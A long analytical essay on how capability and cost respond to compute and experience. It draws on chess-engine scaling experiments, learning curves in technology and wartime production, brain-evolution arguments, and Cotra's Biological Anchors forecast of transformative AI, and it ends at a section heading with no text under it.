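Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of Elo points and multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. The odds are therefore proportional to compute raised to the power of about 0.6, the kind of relationship economists assume. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* credits Neumann and Gros with this point about other board games. Returns still diminish on the odds scale, since ten times the compute gives only four times the odds, but the Elo line alone does not show that compute has an unusually weak effect on chess.

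The same conversion does not apply to weather forecasts. A temperature error in degrees is a physical quantity, and a third of a degree matters about as much to a farmer anywhere on the scale.

### One program at many speeds

The cleanest way to measure the direct response is to run the same program at different speeds. In the 1970s the program Chess 4.5 normally ran on one computer but also played on another that was ten times as fast. Hsu and colleagues report that it was more than one full class (200 points) stronger on the faster machine.

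In 2021 hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, ran a much wider test, reported in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. Stockfish 8, a leading chess engine from 2016, played against copies of itself with half as much time, and hippke repeated the halving 12 times. The table groups the results into three ranges, each covering a 16-fold change in compute.

| Positions searched per move | Gain over the range | Gain per tenfold increase |
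|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,000 | 899 points | 747 points |
| 68,000 to 1.1 million | 403 points | 335 points |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 97 points | 81 points |

The gain per tenfold increase falls from 899 points in the slowest range to 97 in the fastest, a factor of about nine. These numbers are rough. The smallest step, 14 points, comes from only 100 games, and a match of that length has a random error of about 15 to 35 points, depending on how many games are drawn. But errors of this size can't explain such a large drop.

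The position of the bend depends on the program. Houdini 3 gained more than 70 points per doubling up to about 4 million positions per move, whereas Stockfish 8's gains fell below 70 points at around 1 million.

The historical record is close to a straight line even though the curve for a single program bends sharply, probably because programmers kept rewriting their programs for the computers of the day. Each new generation of programs could use speeds at which the previous one had begun to level off, as happened after Belle. The slope of 242 points includes the effect of this rewriting, along with any software improvements that would have happened anyway. It therefore does not measure the direct response, and it could even overstate the total response, which should include only the improvements that faster computers made possible.

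### Old programs on new computers

Researchers can also separate the effects of hardware and software by running old programs on new hardware and new programs on old hardware. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered prizes for such an experiment. He wanted to know how little compute a new program would need to beat an old program running on its original hardware, and how much an old program would need to beat a new program running on modern hardware. He expected the two answers to differ, because some software improvements only help on bigger computers.

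hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, carried out part of this plan with Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s. On a 1994 computer Rebel had a rating of 2415. On a modern one, with about 200 times the compute, it played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 and drew 18. It lost all the others. From this hippke estimated that Rebel's rating had risen to 2689, a gain of 274 points, or about 120 per tenfold increase in compute. The full gap between Rebel on the old computer and Stockfish 13 on the new one was 1,215 points. Faster hardware had closed 23% of it, which left 77% for better software.

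A comparison over a shorter period gave hardware a different share of the improvement. Between 2013 and 2021, good home computers became about eight times as fast. Giving Stockfish 3, from 2013, eight times the compute raised its rating by 189 points, half of its 379-point gap to Stockfish 13 on a rating list that compares many engines. But the size of the gap depends on the choice of opponents. It was 631 points when the Stockfish developers tested their own versions against each other, which would reduce hardware's share to 30%.

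These experiments are small and not fully consistent. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times the compute, or five doublings, to match Stockfish 13. On the measure that puts the gap between them at 379 points, the first three doublings therefore closed 189 points and the last two closed 190, although hippke's other results suggest that later doublings should add less.

The share of the gain credited to hardware also depends on whether hardware or software improves first. Rebel gained 274 points when it went from about 90,000 positions per move to 17.5 million, while the same change is worth roughly 430 points on the curve for Stockfish 8. Going from Rebel on the old computer to Stockfish 8 on the new one gains 887 points in total. Hardware gets credit for 31% of that gain if it improves first and 48% if software does. These shares are approximate because the ratings come from different lists. The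 order matters because the effect of one change depends on the other, as in the table of climate feedbacks, so there is no single correct share for an experiment to find.

The value of better software also depends on the level of play. Stockfish 13 could match Rebel while searching 800 times fewer positions. But at 120 points per tenfold increase, Rebel would need nearly eight more tenfold increases to make up the remaining 941 points, and more if its gains kept shrinking. The same difference in software is therefore worth a factor of 800 at one level of play and perhaps tens of millions at another. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found a less extreme version of this pattern when they compared the Transformer with the LSTM.

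Some evidence comes from programs that improved on unchanged hardware. Hans Berliner, who led the Hitech project, wrote in an online exchange that Hitech's rating had risen from 2150 in 1985 to 2413 in 1990 with no increase in hardware speed (Berliner and Hsu, 1990). On the historical slope, a tenfold increase in computing power would bring a smaller gain than these 263 points. Berliner had an interest in the result because he was arguing that speed was not all that mattered, but the ratings came from competitive play.

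AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the best program's rating on a long-running Swedish list rose almost linearly, apart from a jump in 2008 worth about four years of normal progress. The list had introduced faster test computers, but the software improved at the same time, so the jump does not cleanly measure the effect of either.

### Programs that learn the game

Deep Blue and older versions of Stockfish scored positions using rules that people had written or tuned. DeepMind's AlphaZero learns to score positions by playing against itself. It uses compute both to train a neural network and to search ahead during a game.

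Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used this approach to measure the effect of training compute directly in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and saved copies at many points in training. The copies then played about 700 million games against each other. Jones also matched the best copies against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes.

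Jones took the best rating any network reached at each amount of training compute. As compute grew, these ratings stayed flat at first, then rose by about 500 Elo points per tenfold increase, and levelled off at perfect play. The slope was the same for every board size. The compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column. Results from small boards predicted those from larger ones well.

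Jones notes that a player with twice the compute wins roughly two-thirds of the time, and compares this with a simple game in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. In that game, a player with twice as many draws has odds of exactly 2 to 1, which corresponds to a gain of 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. Elo rises a little faster with compute in Hex, and much more slowly in the historical record of chess. Jones treats the resemblance between Hex and the simple game as a possible coincidence.

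Unlike Stockfish 8, the Hex systems show no gradual decline in returns to compute before they reach perfect play. One difference is that Jones could choose a larger network when more compute was available, whereas Stockfish 8 stayed the same. The Hex result is still a direct response to compute because the learning algorithm did not change, but the system's size adjusted to the compute available.

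Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar patterns in Connect Four and Pentago. To check whether games between similar programs had distorted the ratings, they recalculated them using only games that involved perfect-play solvers. Performance still rose with network size at almost the same rate. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes this work and Jones's as some of the earliest examples of neural scaling laws for systems that learn by trial and error.

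Jones also found that training and search could replace each other. Ten times more training compute let a program reach the same rating with about 15 times less compute during play. He attributes this to search having to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

### What carries over to general AI systems

The board games support the general expectation that performance on a suitable scale rises smoothly with the logarithm of compute over a wide range. They give much less reason to apply a particular rate of gain to other fields. Each tenfold increase in compute added 500 Elo points in Hex and 242 in the history of chess, and for Stockfish 8 alone the gain fell from 747 to 81. An Elo point in chess also has no equivalent in programming or medical diagnosis.

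The rules of chess are fixed, so a program can work out exactly which position follows from each move and use added compute to look ahead through more continuations. An AI system drafting a contract has no exact model of how the other party will respond, so more search may help it less. Chess also has an agreed definition of winning, whereas the gain measured for a general system depends on which tasks are chosen.

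Another difference is that compute in the chess record mostly means search during a game, while language models do much of their computing in training. Counting only the compute used during play can be misleading, as it is in Go. A commenter on Christiano's post points out that KataGo, a neural-network program, can play at a strong amateur level on a single processor core with almost no search. Older Go programs can't reach that level even on large computer clusters. KataGo needed extensive training to become this strong, so its compute during play understates how much it depends on hardware.

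Critics also question whether chess is typical. Another commenter on the same post argues that researchers study it because progress was slow and steady enough to leave a long record. In other problems, a single idea has reduced the compute needed by many orders of magnitude, and a history of those would look nothing like the history of chess. Christiano himself had called chess "not the most relevant domain to future AI". In response to a similar doubt, he said that if several unrelated fields show the same returns to research, neural networks are more likely to show them too. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on choosing the fields before knowing how smoothly they progressed, and chess was already famous for its smooth progress when he proposed the experiment.

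## Falling technology costs and wartime production

Researchers who study technology costs can pool data on dozens of products, from beer to transistors, rather than rely on a single field with a regular trend, such as chess. They can test how well a simple rule would have forecast each product's cost and use the errors to set a range for new forecasts. They can also study American military production in the Second World War, which rose sharply for reasons that had little to do with how fast the technology was improving. The chess record has no comparable increase.

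### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a former chief executive of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use the name Moore's law for a more general rule, in which the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost = B × exp(−mt)

where t is the time in years, m is the rate of decline and B is a constant.

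Theodore Wright proposed a different rule in 1936, after studying aircraft factories. In Wright's law, cost depends on experience, meaning the total number of units produced so far:

cost = B × x^(−w)

where x is experience. If w is 0.32, each doubling of experience cuts the cost by 20%. As *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out, Wright considered only better ways of manufacturing a fixed design. Later researchers have applied his rule to whole industries whose designs kept changing.

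The two laws lead to different policies. A government that wants cheap solar panels should buy a lot of them if Wright's law explains why costs fall. If Moore's law does, buying more panels won't make them cheaper any sooner.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws and four other rules on 62 technologies, with records 10 to 39 years long. For each year in a record, they fitted the rules to the data up to then and forecast the later costs, a form of retrodiction. Five of the rules together produced 37,745 forecast errors.

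Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as accurate. The typical error grew at about the same pace for all five rules, reaching a factor of roughly 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. The errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

The sixth rule, from the economist William Nordhaus, predicted cost from both time and experience. It fitted past data well, but its forecasts of new data had large and inconsistent errors, so Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

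### Why steady growth hides the cause

Nordhaus's rule multiplies the two laws together:

cost = B × x^(−w) × exp(−mt)

Suppose experience grows at a steady rate g, so that x = A × exp(gt), where A is the experience at the start. Substituting this into the rule gives

cost = B × A^(−w) × exp(−(wg + m)t)

Cost now falls at the single rate wg + m. We can estimate this sum from the record, but not w and m separately, because all values of w and m that give the same sum fit the record equally well.

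For example, suppose an industry's experience has grown at a rate of 0.20 a year and its costs have fallen at a rate of 0.10. Experience may have caused most of the decline, with w = 0.45 and m = 0.01, or costs may have fallen mostly with time, with w = 0.05 and m = 0.09. Both explanations fit, because 0.20w + m = 0.10 in each case. A researcher who fitted Wright's law alone would find w = 0.5 either way, which is nearly right under the first explanation and ten times too high under the second.

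The table shows what each explanation predicts for the next ten years, starting from a cost of 100.

| Production over the next ten years | Growth in experience | Cost if experience did most of the work | Cost if time did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surges | 30 times | 20 | 34 |
| Grows as before | 7.4 times | 37 | 37 |
| Levels off | 3 times | 55 | 38 |
| Stops | none | 90 | 41 |

The explanations lead to the same forecast only if production keeps growing as before. A forecaster who expects it to doesn't need to choose between them, but anyone considering a large subsidy or expecting a slump does.

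Real industries are close to this example. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. The w they measured for each technology was also close to its rate of cost decline divided by its rate of growth in experience, as Sahal had predicted. This explains why the two laws forecast about equally well, and why Wright's narrow lead is weak evidence that experience causes costs to fall. Yearly swings in production could help separate the two laws, but experience is a running total, which smooths out most of them.

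Falling costs can also cause production to grow. Clancy, in *How useful are learning curves, really?*, imagines a solar industry in which costs fall 20% every two years for reasons unrelated to production. Each 20% price cut doubles demand, so experience also doubles every two years. Costs would then fall 20% with each doubling of experience, as Wright's law predicts, even though nobody learned anything from making panels.

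Forecasters face the same difficulty with compute and algorithms in language models.

### A tested range with no account of causes

A forecaster can still put a range on future costs without knowing why they fall. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat Moore's law as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + average yearly change + random shock

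In this model, a shock is permanent. If a shortage raises the price of solar panels by 10%, every later forecast starts from the higher price, whereas forecasting with a fitted trend line means assuming that the price will soon return to the line.

Their forecast takes the latest cost and extends the average yearly change over the past N years. In the simplest version of the model, its error has a variance of

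K² × (τ + τ²/N)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks and τ is the number of years ahead. The τ inside the brackets comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The τ²/N comes from error in the estimated trend, which matters more the further ahead one forecasts. The table gives the standard deviation of the forecast error as a multiple of K.

| Years ahead | With 5 years of past changes | With 16 years |
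|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

With five years of data, the error in a twenty-year forecast is about nine times the error in a one-year forecast, and most of the twenty-year error comes from uncertainty about the trend.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies. They based each forecast on only five yearly changes, which let them make 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast period much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size.

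They attributed the difference to shocks that tend to persist, meaning a year of unusually fast progress is often followed by another. Adding one persistence parameter, with the same value for every technology, brought the predicted errors into line with the actual ones. However, they chose the value, 0.63, to match those same errors. Estimates from the individual records averaged only about 0.25, so the parameter may partly compensate for other faults in the model.

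Solar modules cost $0.82 a watt in 2013, and their price had been falling by about 10% a year, with a K of 0.15. Extending that trend to 2030 gives a price of about $0.15 a watt. The model implies a 95% range of about $0.02 to a little over $1, and Farmer and Lafond put the chance that the price would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013 at roughly 5%. Without the persistence parameter, that chance would be about 1%.

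The method uses "no direct information about the underlying technology-specific stories". The errors already include past breaks in the trends, whatever caused them. The method produces a probability range that a forecaster can check against later costs. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) applied a similar test to Wright's law and reports that the two laws usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

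The choice of technologies probably makes the range too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and removed 13 whose full records showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, crude oil and corn. A forecaster partway through one of those records could not have known to exclude that technology. Clancy similarly notes that technologies that never become cheap tend to be forgotten.

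Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. The cost of milk in the United States fell by about 2% a year with a K of 0.02, while the cost of DRAM, a type of computer memory, fell at a rate of 0.45 a year with a K of 0.38. A range calculated for a slowly improving product would therefore be too narrow for a quickly improving one.

A more basic limit is that the range only describes what will happen if the future differs from the past about as much as it usually has. It can't be used to estimate how much cheaper solar panels would become if a government doubled its orders, because that requires separating w from m.

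### Production for war

*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses the Second World War as a natural experiment. American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the country went on to make about two-thirds of the military equipment produced by both sides. Orders followed military need, then levelled off and fell as the war neared its end.

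Wartime data address both problems with ordinary records. Falling prices did little to increase demand, because the armed forces needed the equipment whatever it cost. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Price was one of the government's criteria for placing contracts in 1940, but was not on its March 1942 list. Experience also did not grow at a steady rate, because production rose and then fell.

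Ford began producing the M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Production reached 400 a month by September and dropped sharply by the spring of 1944, but the labour needed for each car continued to fall throughout. This suggests that the savings didn't come simply from making many cars at once. It doesn't show whether experience or time was responsible, since both kept increasing.

To separate them, Lafond and colleagues combined many products. Their main equation is

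change in log cost = time trend + effect of experience × change in log experience

The estimates use three datasets. The first contains 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit, mostly for aircraft but also for ships and Ford products. The second gives monthly production for 523 military products, with an early and a late cost for each. The third contains price indices for branches of the War Department.

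| | Labour per unit | Cost per unit | Contract prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly fall | 6.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Average monthly growth in experience | 20.1% | 7.4% | 3.5% |
| Effect of doubling experience | −14% | −4% | −7% |
| Share of the fall due to experience | 67% | 40% | 46% |
| Share due to the time trend | 33% | 60% | 54% |

The monthly rates are changes in logarithms. For labour, the estimated effect of experience is 0.217. Multiplying this by 20.1% gives 4.4 percentage points of the monthly fall, and the time trend accounts for the other 2.2.

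The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and outside technological progress mattered "in roughly similar proportions". A government that used Wright's law to credit experience with the whole fall in these records would overestimate the benefit of extra production by about half in the labour data and by more than double in the other two.

### How firm the wartime shares are

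The equal split is less certain than the individual percentages suggest, because experience and time were still correlated during the war, at 0.59 to 0.86 in the three datasets. These correlations are lower than in many peacetime studies, where they often exceed 0.9, but still high enough to make the estimates sensitive to the method.

When Lafond and colleagues compared levels of cost in the labour data instead of monthly changes, the time trend shrank to 0.4% a month, about 6% of the total fall, and was no longer statistically significant. They prefer the equation in changes because errors in the levels persist from month to month. In the contract data, neither experience nor time has a statistically significant effect when both are in the equation, and the effect of experience disappears if each branch can have its own time trend. The evidence that experience reduced costs is therefore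 much stronger for aircraft than for military purchases as a whole.

Another weakness is that nobody recorded how much experience manufacturers had before the war. In their *Online Appendix* (2021), Lafond and colleagues call estimating it one of their greatest challenges. For aircraft, they compared about 60,000 planes built before the war with 300,000 built during it, and assumed that every model started with experience equal to about a fifth of its wartime output. Most of the alternatives they tried gave time a larger role, though its share stayed below about 70% unless the assumptions were implausible. The government handbook that lists early and late costs also doesn't make clear whether they are adjusted for inflation.

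The time trend is also hard to interpret. In the labour data it amounts to a fall of about 23% a year, compared with 5 to 10% a year for the cost of many chemicals in Farmer and Lafond's data. Ordinary background progress is unlikely to explain all of it. The trend could include the effects of new factory machinery and the rapid growth of federal research during the war. If the war caused those improvements, the military build-up lowered costs by more than the experience share suggests. Some of the gain credited to experience could instead come from machinery or research that expanded along with production.

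The gains in weapons factories also did not extend to manufacturing as a whole. Field (2023) calculates in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* that manufacturing productivity, counting both labour and capital, fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944. Costs can fall quickly for prioritised products while the wider economy becomes less efficient.

Despite these weaknesses, the war is an uncommon case in which the size of a change in production was recorded and its cause lay mostly outside the technology. A seminar abstract from INET Oxford, the economics institute where Lafond and Farmer work, calls the war "a rare setting" because production first rose and then declined. Peacetime industries seldom shrink by that much, and when they do, the cause is often falling demand for the product.

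The wartime estimates also measure cost rather than capability. Manufacturers mostly built fixed designs, so the hours per armoured car are a reasonable measure of progress. AI developers, by contrast, change what their systems can do with each generation. Cheaper chips let them buy more compute for the same money, but a cost curve can't show how much that compute will improve the next system's capabilities.

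## Human brains and the Biological Anchors forecast

Brains offer some evidence of how much ability extra computation brings, which cost records do not. A human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and humans can do mathematics, write laws and travel to the Moon. Some forecasters ask how much ability larger brains added during human evolution. Others estimate how much computation a brain performs and use that figure to judge how much compute an equally capable AI system would need.

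### What larger brains added

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks whether an AI system that improves itself would speed up or stall. He compares the process to a nuclear reactor, where each neutron leads to k more on average and the reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below. A system that gains a lot of ability from each improvement can use that ability to find more improvements. But if each equal gain in ability takes ten times as much computing power as the last, the process soon stalls. Human evolution is his main evidence against such steeply diminishing returns.

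He uses a factor of four for the difference in brain size, slightly above the usual figure, and thinks it provides very little evidence about the value of size alone. Most of the difference between the two species probably lies in how their brains work, which he calls their algorithms. Natural selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if a larger version of the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough, the path to modern humans would probably have been much shorter.

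A simple equation, which is not Yudkowsky's own, shows the difficulty:

difference in ability = b × log₁₀(ratio of brain sizes) + a

Here b is the ability gained from a tenfold increase in brain size, and a is the ability gained from better algorithms. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, which is 0.48 of a tenfold increase on a log scale. If humans are 10 units ahead of chimpanzees on some scale of ability and size explains the whole lead, b is about 21 units. If algorithms explain 9 of the 10 units, b is only about 2.1. Skulls provide a good record of brain size, but size and algorithms changed together, so comparing humans with chimpanzees can't separate their effects. The same problem arises in industries whose costs fell while production grew steadily.

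Yudkowsky draws a firmer conclusion from the human brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's supply. If a mutation had let the brain do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking had been of little use, selection would have favoured smaller brains that used less energy. Brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as efficient light bulbs can lead people to spend more on lighting.

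This argument shows that larger brains led to more surviving offspring. It doesn't show how much ability they added, because the increase in offspring also depends on how much ability helps an animal reproduce. Brains may have stopped growing because large heads make childbirth difficult, so the halt doesn't show that more tissue would have been useless.

Differences among living people are only weak evidence of how much brain size affects intelligence. Yudkowsky gives a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and measured IQ, but childhood nutrition and illness could affect both. He also notes that some people have brains 25% larger than average, so an increase of that size can't be enough by itself to produce superhuman intelligence.

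### Using history to rule out curves

Yudkowsky proposes using the fossil record to rule out possible curves relating investment to ability, since the record isn't enough to identify a single curve. Each side in the debate would write its view as a set of possible curves, state what each curve implies about the past, and discard those that conflict with the evidence. The remaining curves would give a range of predictions. He expects this to answer a few yes-or-no questions, but doubts that it could give a narrow range for the date of advanced AI.

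Brain size increased far less than a hundredfold between *Australopithecus* and modern humans. This rules out one candidate claim, that the transition should have taken a hundredfold increase even with better algorithms.

Another candidate is that each further improvement in intelligence takes evolution ten times as long as the one before. Yudkowsky replies that the record shows no such slowdown. In his illustration, *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years, and *Homo erectus* to modern humans took 1.8 million. Brain size also grew at a steady or slightly rising pace.

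These intervals would mislead if selection for intelligence had become much stronger over time, because a shorter period could then contain more selection. Yudkowsky accepts that it probably did strengthen, and uses population genetics to limit how far this can rescue the candidate. A mutation that raises its bearer's expected number of offspring by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about

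2 × ln(population) ÷ s

generations. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, the probability is 6% and the spread takes 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.3%, the probability falls to 0.6% and the time rises to 8,750 generations. If the benefit of each mutation had shrunk much further, human intelligence would have stopped evolving.

The formula limits how far reproductive benefits can have shrunk, but a small gain in ability may have brought a large reproductive benefit. Yudkowsky mentions, for example, that if everyone preferred the cleverest available mate, being slightly cleverer would improve a person's reproductive success far more than their scientific work.

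The conclusion also depends on how capability is measured. Chess programs needed exponentially more computing power for equal gains in Elo, and they still became stronger than any human. Nobody has defined a scale that would tell us how many equal gains separate chimpanzees from humans. The evidence therefore rules out extreme claims about the hardware that intelligence requires, but I don't see how it supports Yudkowsky's stronger view that history excludes most regular curves that don't include an intelligence explosion.

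### What selection favoured

Paul Christiano, who proposed the chess experiments described earlier, argues that the comparison with chimpanzees exaggerates the jump. Richard Ngo examines this argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). Natural selection did not favour chimpanzees that were good at science or at building on each other's knowledge, so they are, unsurprisingly, bad at both. AI developers, by contrast, test their systems on useful work throughout development. Christiano therefore expects AI to improve more steadily than the step from chimpanzee to human suggests.

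In a comment on Ngo's post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah compares this to a student who spends years on physics and then picks up abstract algebra quickly. A test of algebra alone would show a sudden jump, even though the student had improved steadily at what they were trying to learn.

If Christiano is right, part of humans' lead over chimpanzees came from putting existing brainpower to new uses. In the example above, chimpanzees bred for the same tasks would then be less than 10 units behind, and a tenfold increase in brain size would add less than 21 units. The comparison could then give an upper limit on the effect of brain size, but the true effect might be far smaller.

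Ngo divides Christiano's argument into two claims. He assigns a 50% probability to the first, that animals would have developed culture much more gradually if selection had favoured it all along, and 30% to the second, that developers will continually pursue every simple change that would make their systems much more capable. A commenter calculated that Ngo should then be about 85% confident that the argument fails. Ngo replied that he had changed his mind only slightly, because at each further level of the debate he was less sure they were arguing about the right thing.

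Ngo doubts the first claim mainly because culture may become useful quite suddenly. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes through an average of 10 learners before someone gets it wrong. At 95%, it passes through 20. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore have a large effect on what a group retains, even under steady selection for culture. Ngo assigns this kind of explanation a probability of 40%. He assigns 45% to one closer to Christiano's, in which there was little selection for culture because selection acts on individuals and language needs both a speaker and a listener.

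Researchers could in principle test the first claim by breeding monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation and seeing whether they advanced smoothly. Shah expects they would, while Ngo leans slightly the other way. Nobody can run this experiment, so both positions rest on little more than intuition.

Culture also makes it harder to tell how much individual humans gained from their larger brains. Stout and Hecht (2017) describe a dispute over whether complex human culture arose mainly because individuals became more intelligent. If it did not, some of the lead that seems to come from brains comes from language and larger populations. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, argues that ancestral humans' abilities rose smoothly with brain size, and that the sharp break came when people began to accumulate knowledge across generations.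 On his account, we could learn little about what larger brains do even from a perfect record of the break.

### From brain computation to a date

The second use of the brain is to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, without a comparison with chimpanzees. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, estimated in 1988 that matching the human brain would take about 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, several years ahead of his forecast, but they did not produce human-level AI. Yudkowsky concluded in 2013 that the growth of computing power was far easier to predict than the amount required, and that a forecast depending on both was therefore unpredictable.

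Ajeya Cotra tried to handle uncertainty about the requirement by considering a very wide range of values. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), she was a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, which asked her to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution.

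The report first estimates how much compute the training would take with 2020 algorithms. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) summarises the six candidate answers, or anchors, and the weight Cotra gave each.

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network that runs on as much computation as a brain and learns from quick feedback | 10³² | 15% |
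| Genome | The same computation, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As above, with slower feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | As above, with very slow feedback | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are much too low.

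The three neural network anchors carry most of the weight. They assume that the system uses about as much computation as a brain to process what a person takes in during one second. Researchers can estimate how many pieces of training data a network needs from its number of parameters, the adjustable values that it learns. The total is then

training compute = computation per second of experience × pieces of data × seconds per piece

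The last term is the horizon, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the system made it better or worse. A system that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that runs a company may wait months. Cotra's short horizons run from 1 second to about 17 minutes, medium horizons extend to about 12 days, and long horizons extend to about 32 years. She called the horizon the largest source of uncertainty.

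### The evolution and lifetime anchors as bounds

The evolution anchor treats natural selection as a search that we know produced human intelligence. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each doing as much neural computation as a nematode, a tiny worm. Over a billion years, a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP would be about 3,000 FLOP per second for each animal.

Developers should be able to search more efficiently than evolution did, because they can choose promising designs, test for intelligence directly, and skip the billions of generations in which brains changed little. The evolution anchor is therefore a loose upper bound on the computation they would need. But it counts only the computation inside nervous systems, so it could be too low if simulating the animals' environment also takes a lot of computation. It could also be too low if intelligence evolved only through unusual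 luck.

The lifetime anchor is low because a child's brain starts with a structure that evolution has already shaped, whereas a new AI system has to get any equivalent from its designers or its training. Cotra's raw estimate was about 10²⁷ FLOP. She raised the median to 10²⁸, partly because human technology is usually less efficient than its natural counterparts. The lifetime anchor is not a strict lower bound, since no law of nature prevents an algorithm from learning more efficiently than a child.

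These two anchors differ by a factor of 10¹³. Cotra combined her anchors by taking a weighted average of their distributions, and the result is nearly as wide as the range the anchors span. Climate scientists could narrow their estimate by multiplying likelihoods because all their evidence concerned one quantity, but Cotra's anchors are rival hypotheses about which quantity matters.

Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, noted that many experts have worked on climate models for decades, while the Biological Anchors method has little history. He still considered it the best available way to estimate when transformative AI will arrive, and wrote a follow-up arguing that its purpose was to bound AI timelines rather than pinpoint them. He based the bound on the claim that developers will probably reach some of the report's more extreme compute levels this century. The bound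 would hold even if the central estimate were far off, as long as the extreme anchors are high enough.

### How fast the requirement comes within reach

The other half of the report estimates how quickly effective compute will grow. Epoch AI describes this half as relatively straightforward because forecasters can extrapolate trends. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would grow quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's richest country.

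Together, the rates after 2025 multiply effective compute by about 2.4 to 2.6 each year. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took around 10²³ FLOP to train, and Cotra's median requirement was about 10³⁵. If effective compute grows 2.5 times a year, covering those twelve orders of magnitude (tenfold increases) takes 30 years, from 2020 to 2050.

The full model also includes limits on each trend and the spread of the anchors. It gives transformative AI a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median year is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

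### Twelve more orders of magnitude

Cotra's median requirement means that, with the algorithms of 2020, a trillion times the compute of GPT-3 would have an even chance of being enough for transformative AI. This is a claim about the direct response to compute. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) turned it into a thought experiment in which all computers suddenly become a trillion times faster in 2016. He asks what researchers would have built by the end of 2020, and whether any of it would have been transformative.

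He describes five projects. One enlarges AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft*, to the size of a human brain and trains it on 30,000 games. Another trains a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters and organises many copies of it into a kind of bureaucracy. The other three simulate evolution, brains, and engineering designs. He estimates a 90% probability that at least one of the projects would have a transformative result.

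His answer has a large effect on the date. Raising the probability from 50% to 80% multiplies all the probabilities below 10³⁵ FLOP by 1.6, if they keep their relative sizes. Cotra's model reached 30% a little after 2040, which becomes 48%, so the median moves from about 2050 to about 2040.

The experiment makes a vague disagreement specific enough to argue about. For instance, Shah pointed out in the comments that researchers had not convincingly simulated a worm with 302 neurons. By his calculation, applying Kokotajlo's brain-simulation method to the worm would take only 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about $3. Kokotajlo replied that a worm's neurons are more specialised, so each is harder to imitate. Shah answered that even if the task were 100 times harder, it would cost only $300.

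Kokotajlo later listed other ways a trillionfold increase in compute might fall short. He put the chance that scaling laws would level off within six orders of magnitude at perhaps 20%. His original 90% is a judgement about designs that nobody has built, and he gave no measurement that would require readers who found Cotra's 50% more natural to change their estimate.

### What went wrong with the forecast

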